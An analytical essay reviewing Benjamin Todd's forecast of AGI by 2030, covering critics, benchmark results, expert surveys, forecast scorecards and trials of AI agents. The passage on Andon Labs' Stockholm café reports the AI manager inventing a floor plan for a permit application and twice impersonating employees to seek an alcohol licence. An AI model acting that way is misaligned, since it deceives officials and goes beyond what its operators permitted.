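Some critics think the problem is how AI learns. Yarrow Bouchard's *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a 2025 forum post, puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II. It first imitated human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even a professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had only 23 years of playing time, so by this measure people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

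Bouchard argues that more computing power can't make up for this, because many skills leave few records to learn from. There are hardly any transcripts of psychotherapy or private business negotiations, for instance. Jobs also keep changing. Top players seem to have learned AlphaStar's weaknesses by facing it repeatedly, while AlphaStar stayed the same.

Slow learning matters less when a company can train a model once and run millions of copies. It matters most where data are scarce or conditions change, as in a lot of messy work, so Bouchard has identified a real weakness. Bouchard's odds of 1,000 to 1 are much harder to defend. Bouchard also wrote that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, and that it wasn't clear even a million times more data and compute would change that. Within a year, an OpenAI model had disproved a well-known conjecture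 in geometry. That doesn't show that AI can learn a job from a few examples, but an argument that led to such a confident and mistaken prediction can't support odds that extreme.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers, made a more moderate version of this case in 2025. Human employees become useful by picking up context and learning from mistakes over months, but AI models don't keep learning this way once training ends. Patel argued that AI couldn't do most jobs without such "continual learning", and that achieving it would probably take a larger breakthrough.

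Coding agents then became very useful in December 2025, without visible progress on continual learning. Wiblin thinks more data and compute had made mistakes rare enough for programmers to hand over well-specified projects. So continual learning wasn't necessary for useful agents, although it may still be necessary for whole jobs. 80,000 Hours suggests that larger models that can process more material at once might be enough.

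In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel announced a change of mind and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so fast in mathematics. Mathematics is among the easiest kinds of work to check, so this progress is weak evidence that AI can handle a messy job today. It is better evidence for a less direct route, in which AI gets good enough at AI research to help find the missing methods, but that depends on how much of AI research is itself messy.

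### Evidence from real work

Wiblin collects several attempts to test AI on work that is closer to a job. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, uses computer-based tasks that experienced professionals wrote for 44 occupations. In September 2025, the best models beat the human answers about 40% of the time. By mid-2026, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. But AI models did the later grading, and the tasks are well-specified parts of jobs.

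AI does worse when it has to decide what to do. Vending-Bench 2 gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run. Models' final balances rose from about $1,000 to $10,000 in a year. The benchmark's creators think a good human player would make over $60,000, which AI would pass with another tenfold rise. But the best strategy in the simulation is rather odd, and some recent models earn less because their developers have trained them to behave more ethically. AA-Briefcase sets a month of work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files. Fable, the best model, met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time.

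In the AI Village, models carry out projects in the real world. Over more than a year, they raised $2,000 for charity, attracted 23 people to an event in a park and sold $200 of merchandise. Earlier models lost track of what they were doing. Newer ones get more done but spend too much time planning and too little acting on their plans.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and sold about $10,400 of coffee and pastries. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application, twice impersonated employees to try to get an alcohol licence, and ordered 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because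 of rent. The shop's AI manager was fairly good at daily operations but gave almost no thought to long-term strategy.

These losses don't show how far AI is behind human managers, since many new cafés fail and nobody ran a matching one with a human in charge. The kinds of mistakes the AI made are more informative, and they suggest the objection is right about judgement and strategy, though AI can now do more of the routine work than sceptics might have expected.

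The most relevant evidence comes from AI companies, because Todd's argument depends on AI becoming good at AI research first. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), AI that can do an intern's work means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

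Two months later, OpenAI published results for tasks from its researchers' work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. So even in coding, AI's strongest field, success depends heavily on the type of task.

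The results look much worse at a higher standard of reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares data from OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on METR's trend. One forecast gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). These ratios are so large partly because the forecast is far above the two to three hours that METR's tasks showed. Three hours is 15 to 20 times the companies' figures.

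Some of this gap may come from how people measure the work. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect its own researchers' speed, their familiarity with the work could account for much of the gap. Staff may also give agents some impossible tasks, and if more than a fifth were impossible, no agent could reach 80% success. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October, but those months allow for only about one doubling at Todd's rate.

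### What would settle the matter

A 15-fold gap is only about 16 months of progress if AI improves as fast on real work as on METR's tasks. OpenAI could test this by repeating its measurements on the same mix of tasks. From 12 minutes, the 80% horizon would grow to about an hour and a half after one year and 13 hours after two if it doubled every four months, but only to 24 and then 48 minutes if it doubled once a year. The slower rate would be strong evidence for the objection, at least in AI research. The faster rate would answer most of the objection in that field if it held for choosing research directions as well as for checks and coding.

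For other jobs, Wiblin would be most impressed if the AI-run shops made a profit and competed successfully with human managers. A fairer test would give human and AI managers the same money, premises and staff, and include enough businesses, run for a year or more, to rule out luck. If AI matched the human managers, it would be hard to argue that messy work is a lasting barrier.

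## How have the article and its critics done against events since March 2025?

On most of the measures Todd chose, AI has improved at least as fast as he projected, and much faster than most researchers and professional forecasters expected. But these measures are mainly test scores and revenue, so they are only weak evidence of when AGI will arrive.

### Company leaders and expert surveys

Todd opened the original article with confident forecasts by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One commenter on the EA Forum called this a weak start because company heads need investors and so gain from making AGI sound close, and compared them to tobacco executives talking about the safety of tobacco. Another commenter pointed out that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in 2023 that something like AGI was two to three years away, and was still giving the same forecast 20 months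 later.

A third commenter answered that Amodei's 2023 forecast was about AI that could pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, while his 2025 forecast was about "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Todd agreed that the two forecasts were compatible, though he thought Amodei had probably been too optimistic in the past. Todd said he had quoted company leaders to check their claims, and that his argument didn't depend on believing them. That seems right, since none of his premises relies on their forecasts.

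Forecasts from independent experts were a harder problem for Todd. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance that AI would automate all jobs by 2116. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2081. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they put the chance of AGI by 2030 at only about 1% in 2022.

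Todd gave the superforecasters little weight because they had answered before ChatGPT came out, had badly misjudged the growth of computing power and had earned their reputations on near-term politics. He also thought the researchers' answers were inconsistent, because they expected AI to do every task better than people decades before it automated every job. In 2023 the researchers had predicted that AI wouldn't write simple Python programs until 2025, although it could probably do so already.

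His separate review, *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?* (2025), lists a weakness for every group:

| Group | Forecast for AGI | Todd's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders, 2025 | Within two to five years | They gain from optimism |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 25% by the early 2030s, 50% by 2047 | Their answers are inconsistent |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2031 | The definition mixes mental work with robotics |
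| Superforecasters, 2022 | 25% by 2047 | Their skill is in near-term events |
| Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, 2023 | About 28% by 2030 | Its members have a special interest in AI |

One commenter complained that Todd played expert opinion up or down depending on whether it supported him. An EA Forum post, *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of…*, warns effective altruists in general against doing this, and adds that people repeat guesses of imminent AGI more often because such guesses are more interesting.

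The review partly answers the complaint, because Todd also criticises the groups who expected AGI soonest. But he gave no rule for combining the different groups' estimates. These run from 1% by 2030 to 50% by 2031, so almost any forecast falls within the range of expert opinion. The surveys therefore give some support to his cautious conclusion and very little to even odds.

### Todd's own scorecard

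In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), posted on 24 October, Todd compared the original article with what had happened. His central claim was that all four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. These are some of his projections beside the latest results from his two articles and from Epoch AI:

| Measure | Projection for end of 2026 | Result |
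|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 50% or far higher | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 6 hours | Over 16 hours by September 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Close to the maximum | 81% at the end of 2025 |
| RE-Bench | Better than experts who have 10 to 100 hours | 1.13 at the end of 2025 (human baseline = 1) |
| Wider economy | Mostly as normal | No large effect on GDP or employment |

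The RE-Bench result doesn't settle that projection, because it compares AI with a single human baseline rather than with experts who have more time. Todd counts about three of his projections as on track and three or four as too slow.

He made formal forecasts from August 2025 as a panelist in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which gathers monthly predictions from 339 experts. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% nine months later. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had scored 53% by the end of 2025.

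Todd's formal forecast for FrontierMath was lower than the range in his own article, and he would have done better to stick with the trend. He explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread the early scores. On a test where scores grow by a steady multiple, going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

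Three of Todd's five formal forecasts are within his stated range, and the other two predicted slower progress than occurred. One of the three was that AI would manage six-hour tasks at 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Todd calls this on track, but the figure was still no more than three hours in September. His median revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, may also have been too optimistic. Superforecasters expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which the two companies had passed by July.

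The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a prize of $1 million each. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve an open problem on that level. The median member of Todd's panel had given a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%. But Eric Schmidt, formerly the head of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

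Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Todd chose the article's benchmarks, picked which forecasts to revisit and graded his own work, so his verdict needs outside checks. His successes and failures are also correlated, because a model that improves at reasoning will probably beat forecasts in both maths and coding.

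Todd's verdict on company leaders looks generous. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks forecasts for 2025 by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk as misses. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, but Wiblin reports that by mid-2026 Claude wrote 80% of new code at Anthropic itself, so the forecast was late even there. Todd's rule also allows a forecast to take three times as long as promised. This adds only a year to a six-month forecast, but it would extend Amodei's January 2025 forecast of "2–3 years" to as late as 2034.

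The ledger is a deliberate collection of the loudest predictions, which tend to be the most extreme. Loud sceptics can look just as bad. Luu notes in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* that Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue grew by 22% the following year.

### Why other scorecards look different

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts were close on most benchmarks. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath (the actual result was 40.7%) and 1.1 on RE-Bench (actual 1.13), but their forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified (88%, actual 81%) and too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62%, actual 82%). They did worse on AI's wider effects.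 They expected three leading companies to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year, but it reached $30 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Progress looks slower than in *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent, all within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised that figure to about 75% in July. SWE-bench scores and AI's contribution to research were behind the scenario, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead.

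At 65% of the scenario's pace, each of its years takes about 18 months, which moves its 2027 events to between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, by the same arithmetic, they would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat later dates, because growth in computing power and research staff will probably slow.

These findings are compatible with Todd's because each scorecard compares progress with different expectations. The same progress can be much faster than superforecasters expected, about what AI enthusiasts expected and slower than in *AI 2027*. The dates also matter, because Epoch AI's review ends in December 2025 and the FrontierMath score more than doubled in the next nine months.

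In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, made ten predictions for the year, and in August she scored them on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. By August, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably make a simple visual novel. It had also produced mathematics good enough for a top journal, though perhaps not a publishable paper. There was no good evidence that it could organise a child's birthday party, and it was far from being able to organise a wedding.

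Cotra concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than predicted, with maths well ahead and logistics roughly on track. Cotra's odds implied that AI would succeed at five tasks by the end of December, and it had succeeded at about four by mid-August, which suggests a similar pace. But Cotra chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

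Accurate short-term forecasts don't show who is right about AGI. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the benchmark scores no more accurately than people who expected them later. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about whether high scores will lead to AI that can do whole jobs.

### The swing of late 2025

During 2025, many people in the field pushed back their AGI forecasts, even though test scores were rising quickly. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, one reason was that insiders had hoped training models on maths and code would also make them much better at messier work, and by late 2025 this mostly hadn't happened. Agents were still too unreliable to be useful, and GPT-5 disappointed the public. In October the programmer Andrej Karpathy called agents "slop" and thought they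 would take another decade to work.

Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made coding agents useful, and Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In January 2026, Wiblin would have been shocked if AI research were fully automated in 2027, but he thought this would become plausible in 2029 or 2030. By July he had moved these dates forward by about a year.

The mood about AI progress changed much more than the rate of progress did. Epoch AI's composite of 40 benchmarks has risen two to three times faster since September 2024 than before, including during the months when the mood was pessimistic, and GPT-5 was on trend.

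One pessimistic argument has lost much of its support. Wiblin claimed in January that more than half of the gains in 2025 might have come from letting models think for longer, which would eventually make AI cost more than human workers. He withdrew much of this after Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that AI's cost on METR's tasks had stayed at around 3% of a person's. The finding also weakens Toby Ord's worry about the cost of running AI researchers, though it comes from one analysis of one set of tasks.

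### The original article's lesser objections

One objection Todd raised to his own argument in 2025 was that new insight would be the hardest thing to automate, so AI might answer difficult questions without discovering anything. This has not held in mathematics, where AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. As recently as July, Wiblin had written that the renaissance in AI mathematics he once expected hadn't arrived.

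Critics also cited a March 2025 test in which no model scored above 5% on writing proofs for the USA Math Olympiad. Todd replied that the test had left out o3, the strongest model. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system reached gold-medal standard at the international olympiad, and a year later several systems got full marks.

It is less clear that AI can have new insights in other fields. The models behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution wrote more than 100 billion tokens, which would take a person over 600 years without a break at 300 tokens a minute. When an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture in May, it worked through the possible approaches until one succeeded, using a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. This works when a failed attempt uses only computing time, but in a laboratory or a business, each attempt may take weeks and its result may be hard to interpret.

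Weak visual perception was another possible obstacle, because an agent has to find the right button to use a computer. AI's score on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025. Claude 3.7 was terrible at Pokémon in March 2025, but by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 could finish a game in about 50 hours using only what was on the screen. The revised article by 80,000 Hours drops this objection from its list but still calls perception a major bottleneck for agents. That sentence is almost unchanged from 2025, so it may be out of date.

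The revised list also leaves out the objection that benchmarks overstate progress, either because models may have seen the answers or because the tasks are too tidy. Leaked answers can't explain success on unsolved problems, and in mathematics, high scores did come before real discoveries. But tidy tasks are still a problem. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench gives quick feedback and involves little parallel work, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code, so a high score doesn't mean that AI can automate research.

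One study that Todd cited as an example of AI helping science has since been discredited. It reported that an AI tool made top materials scientists 80% faster at finding new materials. A commenter who worked in the field objected that this applied only to the best tenth of researchers, and that the number of prototypes had risen by just 20%. Todd replied that this was still a meaningful gain.

The problem turned out to be much worse. MIT investigated the paper, said it had "no confidence" in the data and asked for its withdrawal. The revised article removes the study and explains why in a note. Todd's projections are unaffected, but he had relied on the study when he predicted "many more results like this".

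### Why didn't the odds go up?

Although AI progress exceeded many of Todd's projections, his odds on the fast scenario fell. He had put the chance of transformative AI by around 2030 at about 50%. In the revised article, he gives 40% to its arrival in the next few years, 30% to a middle scenario in which it arrives before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including a wait of decades. Todd says these figures can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day, so a ten-point fall may mean very little. The explanations below are inferences from the two versions of the article.

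Adding the middle scenario could explain the whole change. Todd had only two scenarios in 2025, so he had to count an arrival in 2032 either as "around 2030" or as part of the slowdown. If 10 of the new scenario's percentage points came from the fast scenario and 20 from the slow one, he may have just sorted the same beliefs differently.

Each year without transformative AI also lowers the chance that it arrives by 2030. Suppose ten percentage points of the original 50% chance were for 2025 and 2026. If those years passed without transformative AI, the chance would fall to 44% (40 ÷ 90) unless other evidence raised it. Fast progress may only have offset that drop.

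The stricter definition of AGI probably explains less. It makes AGI by 2030 less likely, but in both versions Todd defines the fast scenario by AI's effects on society. Those effects could come before AI outperforms people at almost every cognitive task. The definition may explain another gap, between the "higher than 50%" chance Todd gives AGI by 2035 and the 70% total for his fast and middle scenarios.

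The objection Todd took most seriously was that AI could improve rapidly at maths and coding yet still struggle with messy work, so rapid gains in those two fields also gave him little reason to raise his odds. AI's continuing weakness at messy work was the only evidence from 2026 that made Wiblin expect AGI later.
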